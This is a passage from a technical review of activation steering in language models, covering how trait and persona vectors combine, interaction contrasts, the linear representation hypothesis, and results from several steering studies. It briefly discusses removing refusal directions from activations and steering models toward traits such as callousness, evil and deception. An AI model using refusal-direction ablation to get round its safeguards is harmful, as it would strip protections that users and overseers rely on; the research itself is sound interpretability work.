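Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, demonstrated the problem in real models. They took the standard direction for refusal, constructed a second one orthogonal to it, and removed one direction at a time from the activations. If $v$ has length 1 and $r$ is orthogonal to it, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

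$$r^\top(x-vv^\top x)=r^\top x.$$

This holds only at the point of removal. Removing either direction made the activations in later layers express the other less strongly than in a normal run, because nonlinear layers carried the effect from one direction to the other.

The team therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one does not change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. The team trained directions to meet this criterion and found several that affected refusal but barely affected each other.

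Nearly orthogonal vectors can also change the same behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of an AI agent. The vectors for eagerness to use tools and risk-taking came from the same layer and had a cosine similarity of −0.017, but both made the agent ask its user for help less often. The angle between two vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether they change the same behaviours. This shared effect doesn't show that the traits interact, because the two effects might simply add.

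Big Five vectors are not close to orthogonal. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosines as large as .68, between extraversion and openness, and reports that forcing the vectors to be orthogonal made steering much weaker.

Two directions can interact in the model's behaviour even if they are independent in its representations. They could pass through every layer without affecting each other, and the model could still cause harm only when activations along both are high.

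### Harm that needs both traits, or exactly one

These are three simple rules for when harm occurs, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm:

| Rule | Neither trait | Carelessness only | Callousness only | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly one (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce even AND, which seems to be the clearest case of a harmful combination because neither trait causes harm alone. If each vector adds 1 to a score and the model causes harm when the score exceeds 1.5, harm occurs only with both vectors. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 turns AND into OR without changing the vectors or their weights, and the contrast (harm with both vectors minus the sum of harm with each alone) changes from 1 to −1.

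Real models have gradual thresholds, but the same thing happens. Suppose each vector adds 4 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and one request starts at −6 while a more tempting one starts at −2:

| Request | Neither vector | Either one | Both | Contrast in probability | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less tempting | 0.2% | 11.9% | 88.1% | .645 | 0 |
| More tempting | 11.9% | 88.1% | 99.8% | −.645 | 0 |

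In a test with equal numbers of both requests, the average contrast in probability would be zero, even though the vectors interact strongly on each request. In log-odds, each vector has the same effect throughout.

AND is also easy to prevent with linear steering. Subtracting enough of either vector keeps the score below the threshold, even when the prompt encourages both traits. But the model also loses that trait when it would have been harmless.

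No weighted sum with a single threshold can reproduce XOR, where harm occurs only when exactly one of two vectors is added. Suppose the score starts at $s$, the vectors add $w_1$ and $w_2$, and harm occurs above $t$. Harm with either vector alone requires $s+w_1>t$ and $s+w_2>t$, which add up to $2s+w_1+w_2>2t$. Avoiding harm when neither or both are added requires $s\le t$ and $s+w_1+w_2\le t$, which add up to $2s+w_1+w_2\le 2t$ and contradict the first result.

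XOR is an extreme crossover interaction, and a weighted sum still can't represent it if the threshold is replaced with another rising curve. A vector that raises the weighted sum does so whatever the level of the other trait, so its effect on harm never changes direction. A weighted sum followed by a rising curve can therefore produce only interactions that a change of scale would remove.

The later layers of a network are not limited to one rising curve. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the corresponding vector is present and 0 otherwise, two ReLU units are enough to compute XOR:

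$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

Adding steering vectors could therefore trigger an XOR that training had already built into the network, but the engineer could not create one by choosing $a$ and $b$.

An XOR pattern can also appear because a token's probability can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that this happens to most tokens in a simplified model, even though each token's score changes at a constant rate as steering increases. A token's probability rises only while its score grows faster than the probability-weighted average across all tokens. Stronger steering shifts probability to the tokens whose scores grow fastest, which raises that average above the growth rates of nearly all other tokens. The peak comes at a different strength in each context. Experiments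 on eleven language models supported the theory.

Suppose a model can refuse, give a harmful answer or produce nonsense. Refusal always has a score of 0. The harmful answer starts at −5 and gains 10 from each vector, while nonsense starts at −20 and gains 20. With neither vector, the softmax gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.7%. With one vector it is 98.7%, and with both it is 0.7% again because the model almost always produces nonsense. If a judge counts nonsense as harmless, oversteering would produce an almost perfect XOR in the results, with a contrast of −1.96. Experimenters can detect this by reporting the share of incoherent answers in each cell.

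The response to a single vector can be just as irregular in real models. In Yap's experiments, the unsteered agent used no tools in 38% of scenarios. Doubling the standard strength of the tool-use vector raised this to 58%, but tripling it lowered this to 26% and more than tripled the average number of tool calls. An experimenter who tested only two strengths could reach opposite conclusions about the vector's effect, depending on which two they chose.

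### What a fixed vector cannot do

Additive steering moves every activation at a layer by the same amount. If prompts $A$ and $B$ produce activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, then

$$(h_A+v)-(h_B+v)=h_A-h_B.$$

Adding a fixed steering vector changes the model's activations in the same way on every prompt, although the effect on the output can differ because later layers are nonlinear. A fixed vector therefore cannot implement a rule such as "reduce carelessness only if the model is being callous".

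*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes a more general method that includes fixed-vector steering as a special case. A small network learns a curve $\gamma$ through activation space along which a concept gets stronger, and a second function $e$ estimates how far along the curve an activation $x$ lies. To steer by $\alpha$, the method moves that far along the curve and adds the resulting displacement:

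$$x'=x+\gamma(e(x)+\alpha)-\gamma(e(x)).$$

If the curve is a straight line, $\gamma(z)=c+zw$, the displacement is $\alpha w$ for every input, which is ordinary steering. If the curve bends, the displacement depends on the current activation.

Whether this limit matters for harm depends on what else the engineer can steer. In the earlier crossover example, carefulness cut harmful answers from 10% to 4% in a kind model but raised them from 20% to 30% in a callous one. Suppose half of all prompts make the model kind and half make it callous. Without steering, 15% of answers are harmful. Adding carefulness on every prompt raises this to 17%, and adding it only when the model is kind lowers it to 12%.

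But if the engineer can also make the model kind on every prompt, adding both kindness and carefulness everywhere lowers the rate to 4%, so a fixed pair of vectors does better than the conditional rule despite the crossover. An interaction alone therefore does not rule out linear steering. The objection also requires that no single combination of traits is safe for all inputs, or that the engineer cannot reach the safe combination. The second possibility is realistic, since *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that explicit personality cues in the prompt override the steering vectors.

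### The linear representation hypothesis and its exceptions

The linear representation hypothesis is about how a model stores information, and it does not imply that effects on behaviour are additive. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a single line and that the model's state at any moment is a sum of relatively few such representations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features this way from linear accessibility, which means that the next layer can recover each feature with a linear probe.

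One condition of the formal definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) is that adding an attribute's direction makes the attribute more probable, but the size of the increase can differ when another attribute is present. A model could therefore satisfy the definition and still cause harm only when two traits are both high.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the evidence on both sides. Earlier studies found linear representations of refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and truthfulness, among other things, which is encouraging for persona vectors. The known exceptions include:

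- circles for days of the week and months of the year;
- spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table;
- concentric layers, like an onion, for token positions in a recurrent network.

The exceptions in the survey refute the strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features, but none of them is a character trait. The weak version covers only some features, so its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and to state whether the model uses the feature or a probe can merely read it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

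How well a linear probe works can depend heavily on the choice of feature. One study in the survey trained linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy. A stone is white when exactly one of two things is true: the stone is mine, or I am playing black. Because this relationship is an XOR, linear probes can fail to detect colour even when they detect ownership perfectly.

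Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", then replaced Monday's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the models do use the circle. The circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace, but that subspace is a plane, so describing it takes two directions.

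A fixed vector works badly on such a feature. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday forward by one day. Adding the same vector to Thursday moves it 18 degrees back towards Wednesday, because "forward" points in a different direction on that side of the circle. If callousness changed in character as it grew stronger, a callousness vector could have a similar problem. This is speculation, and Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had not found more features of this kind.

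### A direction for the combination

So far, each vector has represented one trait. An engineer could also extract a vector for a combination, by averaging the activations from prompts that elicit both traits and subtracting the average from the other three cells. Let $\mu_{00}$ be the mean activation with neither trait, $\mu_{10}$ and $\mu_{01}$ the means with one, and $\mu_{11}$ the mean with both. If $v_1=\mu_{10}-\mu_{00}$ and $v_2=\mu_{01}-\mu_{00}$, the interaction contrast in the activations is

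$$u=\mu_{11}-\mu_{10}-\mu_{01}+\mu_{00},$$

and the new vector works out as

$$\mu_{11}-\tfrac13(\mu_{00}+\mu_{10}+\mu_{01})=\tfrac23(v_1+v_2)+u.$$

If $u$ is zero, the combination vector is two thirds of $v_1 + v_2$. It adds a new direction only if $u$ points outside the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. It is therefore better to compute $u$ directly and check, with fresh prompts, that it is larger than sampling noise.

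When $u$ points outside that plane, the network has a separate direction for the combination, and linear methods such as adding a fixed vector can handle it. Suppose the mean activations are (0,0,0) with neither trait, (1,0,0) with carelessness, (0,1,0) with callousness and (1,1,1) with both. The third coordinate represents AND, since it is 1 only when both traits are present. If the later layers cause harm in proportion to this coordinate and ignore negative values, subtracting (0,0,1) prevents the harm and leaves both traits as they were. Subtracting $v_1$ or $v_2$ could not do that. The weighted sum $x_1+x_2-2x_3$ gives XOR, since it is 1 when exactly one trait is present and 0 otherwise. Studies with probes have begun to test whether models have such directions.

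Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test for personality in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. Their data contain self-descriptions of more than 2,100 fictional characters, each scored on eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency. To make a joint vector for two tendencies, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and subtracted the average activation of the bottom ten from that of the top ten. They then tried to rebuild the joint vector as a weighted sum of the two tendencies' individual vectors.

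Across twelve pairs and three models, a weighted sum of the correct single-trait vectors approximated the joint vector better than a weighted sum of unrelated vectors did, but it left a substantial part unexplained. This remainder is weaker evidence of a combination direction than it seems. Characters can have a high summed score without scoring high on both traits, and the comparison leaves out characters who score high on only one. Each vector also came from different characters, with ten in each group, so sampling noise would leave a remainder even if the true vectors added perfectly. Zai and colleagues also leave open whether the weighted sum would steer behaviour as well as the joint vector does.

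*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes a related test, measuring the cosine similarity between a vector for a failure such as sycophancy and a weighted sum of trait vectors. A high cosine would not be enough to show that the two vectors have the same effect, because the curvature is uneven and a small difference between them can lie along a direction where it is high. The proposal sensibly also includes steering with the weighted sum.

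### Combining a persona with a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, measured the interaction contrast directly in activations, but for a persona and a task instead of two traits. Each test used four prompts: a baseline, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with both, such as asking the model to review a software design as an experienced engineer. Xu subtracted the baseline activation from the other three to get $\Delta_X$ for the persona, $\Delta_Y$ for the task and $\Delta_{XY}$ for both. The interaction is $\Delta_{XY}-\Delta_X-\Delta_Y$, the same calculation as $u$.

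To see whether the interaction mattered, Xu ran the full prompt but replaced the activation at one position with the additive prediction, the baseline plus $\Delta_X+\Delta_Y$. The outcome was the KL divergence over the next ten tokens, which is zero when the model's predictions are the same as without the replacement. Xu treats values below 0.1 as close to unchanged. With eight detailed personas and six tasks, these were the median values in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google:

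| Position of the replacement | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| First token of the answer | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |
| Second token of the answer | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.138 |

The additive prediction works well in early and middle layers, around the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins, and gets worse in later layers. Two small Qwen models showed a broadly similar pattern. The interaction vector $u$ was often large even where replacing the activation made little difference, so its size is not a reliable measure of its effect on behaviour.

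However, the persona's text was still in the prompt, and attention could retrieve it for every later token. In one test, Xu checked answers to 24 prompts for words typical of the persona. These words appeared in 16 normal answers, 14 answers with the additive prediction, and 15 answers after Xu subtracted the persona's contribution at that position, but in only one answer without the persona text. Subtracting the contribution barely changed the count, so the similar count with the additive prediction is weak evidence that the prediction preserves the persona's effect. The KL values would be more convincing alongside values for a replacement that left the persona out.

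Xu then deleted the persona from the prompt and tried to replace it with the stored additive prediction at layer 14. The median KL divergence from the model's behaviour with the full prompt fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the real activation from the full prompt, which includes the interaction, lowered it only to 2.64. The main problem was therefore that one vector at one position cannot replace a passage of text that the model keeps attending to as it generates, not that the effects of the persona and the task failed to add. Inserting the prediction at up to nine layers did not help much either. Engineers add persona vectors at every generated token, which avoids part of this problem, so Xu's result does not show that persona vectors fail.

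Prompting for two traits and adding two steering vectors are different interventions. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation from any prompt is zero. The theorem would hold even if the two activations differed by a trivial amount. Still, an interaction found with prompts may disappear or change sign when an experimenter steers the same two traits.

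## Steering several traits at once

Two steering vectors can interact because a model's layers are nonlinear, but only an experiment can show how much a given pair does. Most published experiments measure how strongly a model expresses each trait when researchers steer two or more together. The traits can combine almost perfectly at moderate steering strengths but often weaken each other at high ones, probably in large part because strong steering pushes the activations too far.

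### Designing the experiment

A factorial steering experiment tests every combination of two vectors' settings. It needs at least the four cells of the interaction contrast: no vector, each vector alone, and both together. Negative doses (the dose is the coefficient on a vector) are worth adding so that each trait has a suppressed, a normal and a strengthened setting. This makes nine cells, including two that strengthen one trait and suppress the other.

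The cells differ in how far they push the activations, as well as in which traits they target. For two vectors of length 1 whose cosine similarity is $c$,

$$\|v_1+v_2\|=\sqrt{2+2c},\qquad \|v_1-v_2\|=\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

| Cell | Vector added | Length if orthogonal | Length if $c=.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | none | 0 | 0 |
| One trait | $\pm v_1$ or $\pm v_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both, same sign | $v_1+v_2$ or $-v_1-v_2$ | 1.41 | 1.79 |
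| Both, opposite signs | $v_1-v_2$ or $v_2-v_1$ | 1.41 | 0.89 |

Adding two orthogonal steering vectors of equal length shifts a model's activations $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding either one alone, and this can look like an interaction between the traits. Suppose a model's helpfulness depends only on the length of the shift, not its direction, and scores 95 without steering, 90 after a shift of 1 and 60 after a shift of 1.41. The interaction contrast is $60-90-90+95=-25$, even though neither trait is related to helpfulness.

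Opposite signs help to detect this. When the vectors are orthogonal, all four cells with two vectors have the same length, so damage of this kind produces the same contrast in each. An interaction that comes from the curvature term $ab\,v_1^\top Hv_2$ changes sign when one of the doses does. Let $C_{++}$ be the contrast for $v_1+v_2$, and $C_{+-}$ the contrast for $v_1-v_2$, which uses the cell with $-v_2$ alone. Then

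$$\tfrac12(C_{++}-C_{+-})$$

cancels the damage and keeps the interaction. The cancellation fails when the vectors overlap. At a cosine of .6, the opposite-sign combination is shorter than either vector alone, so it may look harmless simply because it is weak.

A more general control replaces $v_2$ with a random vector $r$ of the same length and measures the effect of $v_1+r$. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, $r$ is almost exactly orthogonal to $v_1$, so the combined vector is again about 1.41 times as long as $v_1$ alone. If $r$ weakens the first trait as much as $v_2$ did, the second trait is not responsible. The test needs several random vectors because the result from one could be due to chance. Even then, the control may disturb the model too little, because real steering vectors lie partly along the directions to which the later layers are most sensitive, and random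 vectors probably do so less. A stricter control shuffles the labels on the trait-expressing and trait-suppressing answers, runs the normal extraction recipe, and rescales the resulting vector to the same length.

The most important sense of "equal dose" is that each trait gets the same dose in the pair as it got alone, which rules out averaging the two vectors. However, adding them at full dose makes the combined vector longer. Dividing both doses by $\sqrt2$ would equalise the length (for orthogonal vectors) but give each trait only 71% of its dose. Since no single condition can hold both dose and length constant, it makes sense to run both versions, and to test each vector alone at 1.41 times its normal dose. The two traits should also be about equally strong when steered alone, which may take unequal coefficients.

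Finally, every cell needs a score for each trait and a coherence score, which is usually a judge's rating from 0 to 100. With only one trait's score, the experimenter can't tell whether the two traits weaken each other or one takes over.

### What happens to one trait as the dose grows

Increasing a steering vector's coefficient strengthens its trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including the Big Five traits, deception, punctuation habits, and personas such as pirates and Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. Trait expression peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily as the coefficient increased, and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

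Bas and Novak report that scores for personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as manipulation peaked lower and declined sooner than scores for stock characters and style cues. In their comparison of steering with prompting, however, steered personality traits scored higher than stock characters, averaging 90.8 against 67.1. The rise and fall in scores is therefore better established than the order of the categories. Steered outputs were also much less coherent than prompted ones, with average coherence scores of 49 and about 88.

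The best steering coefficient is hard to predict. In one test across 50 behaviours, the gap between the trait-expressing and trait-suppressing examples behind a vector had a correlation of only −.05 with how well the vector steered. With more examples, a vegan persona could be steered at higher coefficients before output quality collapsed. Each vector therefore needs to be tested at a range of coefficients, on the same model and the same kind of question as the main experiment.

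Given these curves, an experiment that steers two traits at their peak doses is likely to find that they weaken each other, whereas weak steering tends to look additive. Suppose two vectors of equal length have a cosine of .5, and the engineer gives each the dose at which its trait peaks. Adding the second vector moves the activation half a dose further along the first vector's direction. This takes the first trait past its peak, so its score falls, just as it would have if the engineer had increased its own dose by half. Testing each pair at two or three doses would show whether the traits are weakening each other in this way or are still in the additive range.

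### All pairs of 19 traits

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of pairs, covering all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. The traits include the Big Five, evil, sycophancy, humour and sarcasm. The team added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the highest in their single-trait tests. They then compared each trait's score in the pair with its score when steered alone, and sorted the pairs as follows:

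- constructive, if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell by more than 20 points;
- dominant, if one trait scored at least 50 while the other fell by more than 20;
- destructive, if both fell by more than 20.

The definitions overlap slightly, since a pair that falls from 95 and 95 to 60 and 60 meets the last two. The team counted 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs. The outcome depended heavily on whether the traits were "natural", meaning that the model already expressed them strongly and steering added little, or steerable:

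| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores (0–200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 172 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 119 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71 |

Destructive pairs occurred only among steerable traits. This is partly to be expected, because a steerable trait's score can fall whenever its own vector stops working. A natural trait such as conscientiousness scores at least 70 without steering, so the other vector would have to override the model's default behaviour for the pair to be destructive.

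The labels leave out the second vector's own effect on the first trait, so they are not interaction contrasts. Suppose a model scores 40 for humour without steering, 90 with a humour vector, 15 with a sombre vector and 65 with both. Humour is 25 points lower with both vectors than with the humour vector alone, which is enough to count against the pair. But the interaction contrast is $65-90-15+40=0$, because the sombre vector lowers humour by 25 points with or without the humour vector.

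For a trait that starts near zero, however, a large fall implies an interaction. The second vector can't lower a score of zero, so alone it either leaves the trait unchanged or raises it. If steering with both vectors gives a score more than 20 points below that from the trait's own vector alone, the contrast must be at least that negative, apart from noise. Pairs of steerable traits with low starting scores, probably including several of the hostile ones, therefore provide evidence of non-additive expression.

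The cause of the interaction is less clear. The destructive pairs included angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, which are hardly opposites, so conflicting meanings can't be the whole explanation. Another plausible explanation is overshooting, where the two vectors together push the model too far. Destructive pairs had the highest average cosine similarity, at .24, against .13 for constructive pairs and −.02 for dominant ones. If the two vectors in each pair had equal lengths, the combined push would be about 1.57, 1.50 and 1.40 times as long as a single one, respectively. But constructive pairs would then have a longer push than dominant pairs, so length alone doesn't explain the outcomes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is useful but insufficient for predicting how a pair will behave.

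They also acknowledge that they did not run random vectors of matched length, vectors from shuffled labels, or a systematic set of negative doses. These controls could separate the effect of particular traits from a general effect of strong steering. The pair data also have no variance estimates, so nobody knows how many of the 171 labels would change if the experiment were repeated. Rerunning the same pairs at a coefficient of 1 would help explain the destructive ones. If most of them became constructive, the dose would be the main cause.

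### Whether removing the overlap helps

If overlapping vectors caused the problem, making them orthogonal should fix it. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with Big Five vectors in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered one trait at a time in both directions, interviewed the model with a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini score all five traits from 1 to 5. They measured a vector's effect on each trait as the score after positive steering minus the score after negative steering.

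They compared several ways of removing overlap between vectors. The best known, Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first vector unchanged and removes from each later vector any component along the earlier ones. If two vectors are 60 degrees apart, the second turns by 30 degrees and the first doesn't move, so the result depends on the order. Symmetric orthonormalisation treats the vectors equally and turns each by 15 degrees.

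In Llama, before any correction, the openness vector raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5, so the unintended effect was larger than the intended one. After symmetric orthonormalisation, the vector raised openness by 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, but it also raised extraversion by 3.0 and agreeableness by 2.7. The side effects were similar in Ministral, although its neuroticism vector barely changed neuroticism with or without the correction. Gram–Schmidt did worse in one respect, because in Llama the corrected conscientiousness vector *lowered* conscientiousness by 3 points. Steering reduced fluency under every method.

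This experiment steered one trait at a time, so it measured spillover, the main effect of one trait's vector on another trait. Spillover can be additive, so it doesn't show that traits interact. Some of it may also come from the judge, which could give answers that sound warm and capable better scores on every trait.

If spillover is additive, an engineer can correct for it by choosing the doses jointly, but the correction may be expensive. In the orthonormalised Llama results, the openness vector raises openness by 2.90 and agreeableness by 2.70, while the agreeableness vector raises them by 2.89 and 3.67. To raise openness by one point and leave agreeableness alone, the doses $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

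$$2.90a+2.89b=1,\qquad 2.70a+3.67b=0.$$

One unit is the full range from negative to positive steering. The solution is $a=1.29$ and $b=-0.95$. If the engineer did not mind a change in agreeableness, an openness dose of 0.34 would be enough. Keeping agreeableness constant takes nearly four times that dose, plus a large negative dose of the agreeableness vector, which might make the model's output incoherent.

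*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compared three sets of traits in three model families. Effective rank describes how many independent directions a set of vectors spans, and is 100% when all of them are at right angles. It was 97–99% for the Big Five and Myers–Briggs vectors, but only 85% for an ad hoc collection of traits. Removing the overlap with Gram–Schmidt changed behaviour very little.

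The near-orthogonality seems to conflict with the large cosines between Big Five vectors in other studies. Part of the conflict may come from using effective rank as the measure, because a high effective rank is compatible with a fair amount of overlap. Under a common definition based on the entropy of the singular values, five vectors with a cosine of .3 between every pair still have an effective rank of about 97% of its maximum. Another part may come from the training examples, since different examples produce different vectors for the same trait.

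The two papers mostly agree that removing the geometric overlap does little to make traits independent in behaviour. This is expected, given the curvature of the later layers.

### Adding two, three and four vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, studied writing styles, such as a formal tone, rhyme or heavy use of emojis. They built 36 vectors for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For each vector they searched for the layer and coefficient that gave the strongest expression while keeping average coherence at 75 or above, a stricter threshold than the usual 50. They then combined vectors in several ways:

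- adding both at full strength after removing the second vector's overlap with the first;
- adding each at full strength at its own layer;
- averaging the two tuned vectors;
- scaling both to length 1, averaging them, and multiplying by a fixed number at layer 16 or layer 20.

When the two vectors had different best layers, the first and third methods reverted to the second. The table gives the results for pairs, on scales from 0 to 100.

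| Method | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

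Steering several traits at once reduced their expression by 16 to 40 points compared with steering each alone, with every method tested. On summaries and emails steered with four vectors, most methods produced no net expression of the requested styles.

The falls probably have different causes. Methods that keep both vectors at full strength produce largely incoherent text. That is almost built into the design, because tuning had already pushed many single vectors close to the coherence limit, and a second vector takes the activations well past it. The methods that average unit vectors keep the text coherent, but they shrink each trait's dose as the number of traits grows. With $n$ vectors and a multiplier $\alpha$, each trait gets $\alpha/n$. If the vectors are orthogonal, the total push has length

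$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sqrt n=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}.$$

Going from two traits to four therefore halves the steering strength per trait and shortens the combined steering vector by 29%. This fits the paper's odd result that coherence under these methods rose with the number of traits. The traits may be expressed more weakly simply because each one is steered less strongly.

So the experiment is good evidence that combining vectors is hard in practice, but only weak evidence that particular styles interact. Testing for interactions would require comparing each pair with single vectors at the same reduced strength, and with a style vector plus a random one. Subbiah and colleagues suggest increasing the multiplier as the number of traits grows, which would add another setting to tune.

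### Where traits combine well

Feng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for simple addition. One of their tests includes all four cells of the factorial design, using inventive and nervous vectors at a dose of 1 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also scored carelessness, which neither vector targets but which overlaps with nervousness (cosine .60). The last row of the table is the interaction contrast, calculated from their scores.

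| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| *Interaction contrast* | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The effects are additive to within one point, including the spillover into carelessness. However, the team tested only one pair of vectors and chose two that barely overlap. They also used a dose of 1, well below the 2.5 that Zeng and colleagues used. The nervousness score rose from 45.6 to 96.8 at a dose of 2, so neither vector was near its limit on that trait at a dose of 1.

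In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues held an outgoing vector at a dose of 1 and varied a compassionate vector from −1 to 2, with three runs per setting. At layer 20, extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1 while agreeableness went from 85.3 to 98.4. The pattern was nearly the same at the four neighbouring layers. They take this as causal evidence that the two vectors are independent, and the compassionate vector did have very little effect on extraversion.

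It does not establish that the effects on agreeableness add, because the outgoing vector was never off. Their earlier single-vector test supplies the missing cells, since it used the same model, layer and judge. There, a compassionate dose of −1 lowered agreeableness from 90.8 to 71.8, a fall of 19 points. With the outgoing vector on, the same dose lowered it only from 91.0 to 85.3. The contrast is

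$$85.3-91.0-71.8+90.8=13.3.$$

The corresponding contrast for positive compassionate doses is about 1 point or less, but agreeableness was already above 90 and had little room to rise. The cells come from separate experiments, so the 13 points could reflect some difference between those experiments. If the 13-point figure is right, the outgoing vector protects agreeableness against suppression, and a design with only positive doses would have missed this effect.

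The team also built a system that changes the steering coefficients during a conversation. Before each reply, the model predicts a coefficient from −2 to 2 for each Big Five dimension. The system drops the small coefficients and adds the weighted sum of the remaining trait vectors. Across seven models, a judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones 73–91% of the time. Because the coefficients depend on the conversation, this system is not limited in the way a fixed vector is. However, comparing steered replies with unsteered ones does not test whether the traits' effects add.

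Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trace part of the interference to the way engineers build vectors. Each vector normally comes from the activations of an unsteered model. Once the first vector has shifted the activations, a second one from a later layer may no longer point in the right direction. Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, takes this shift into account:

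1. Train a linear probe to separate text high and low on the first trait, and use its weights as the first steering vector.
2. Steer the model with that vector at randomly chosen strengths and record the activations at a later layer.
3. Train the second probe on a mixture of these shifted activations and unsteered ones, so that it learns a direction that works in both.
4. Repeat for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors in use.

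The team tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one target profile of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the traits from 1 to 5. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, so a large rise is a sign of degraded output.

| Steering | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
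| Vectors trained separately | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

The separately trained vectors nearly tripled perplexity and hardly changed the traits, while the adapted ones changed all three traits substantially and raised perplexity much less. During use, the method still adds fixed vectors with fixed weights. A failed combination therefore doesn't show that addition can't work, because a different set of vectors may succeed.

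The result covers one profile, and without scores for each trait steered alone at the same doses, it cannot be used to estimate how the traits interact. The scores also come from short sentences in which the steered model describes itself, and these descriptions can differ from its behaviour. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the safe dose for each trait falls as an engineer steers more traits at once.

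A simpler remedy is to apply each vector at its own layer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined a vector for the output language with one for conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each vector to length 1 and applied it at the layer and strength that had worked well for it alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they applied the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

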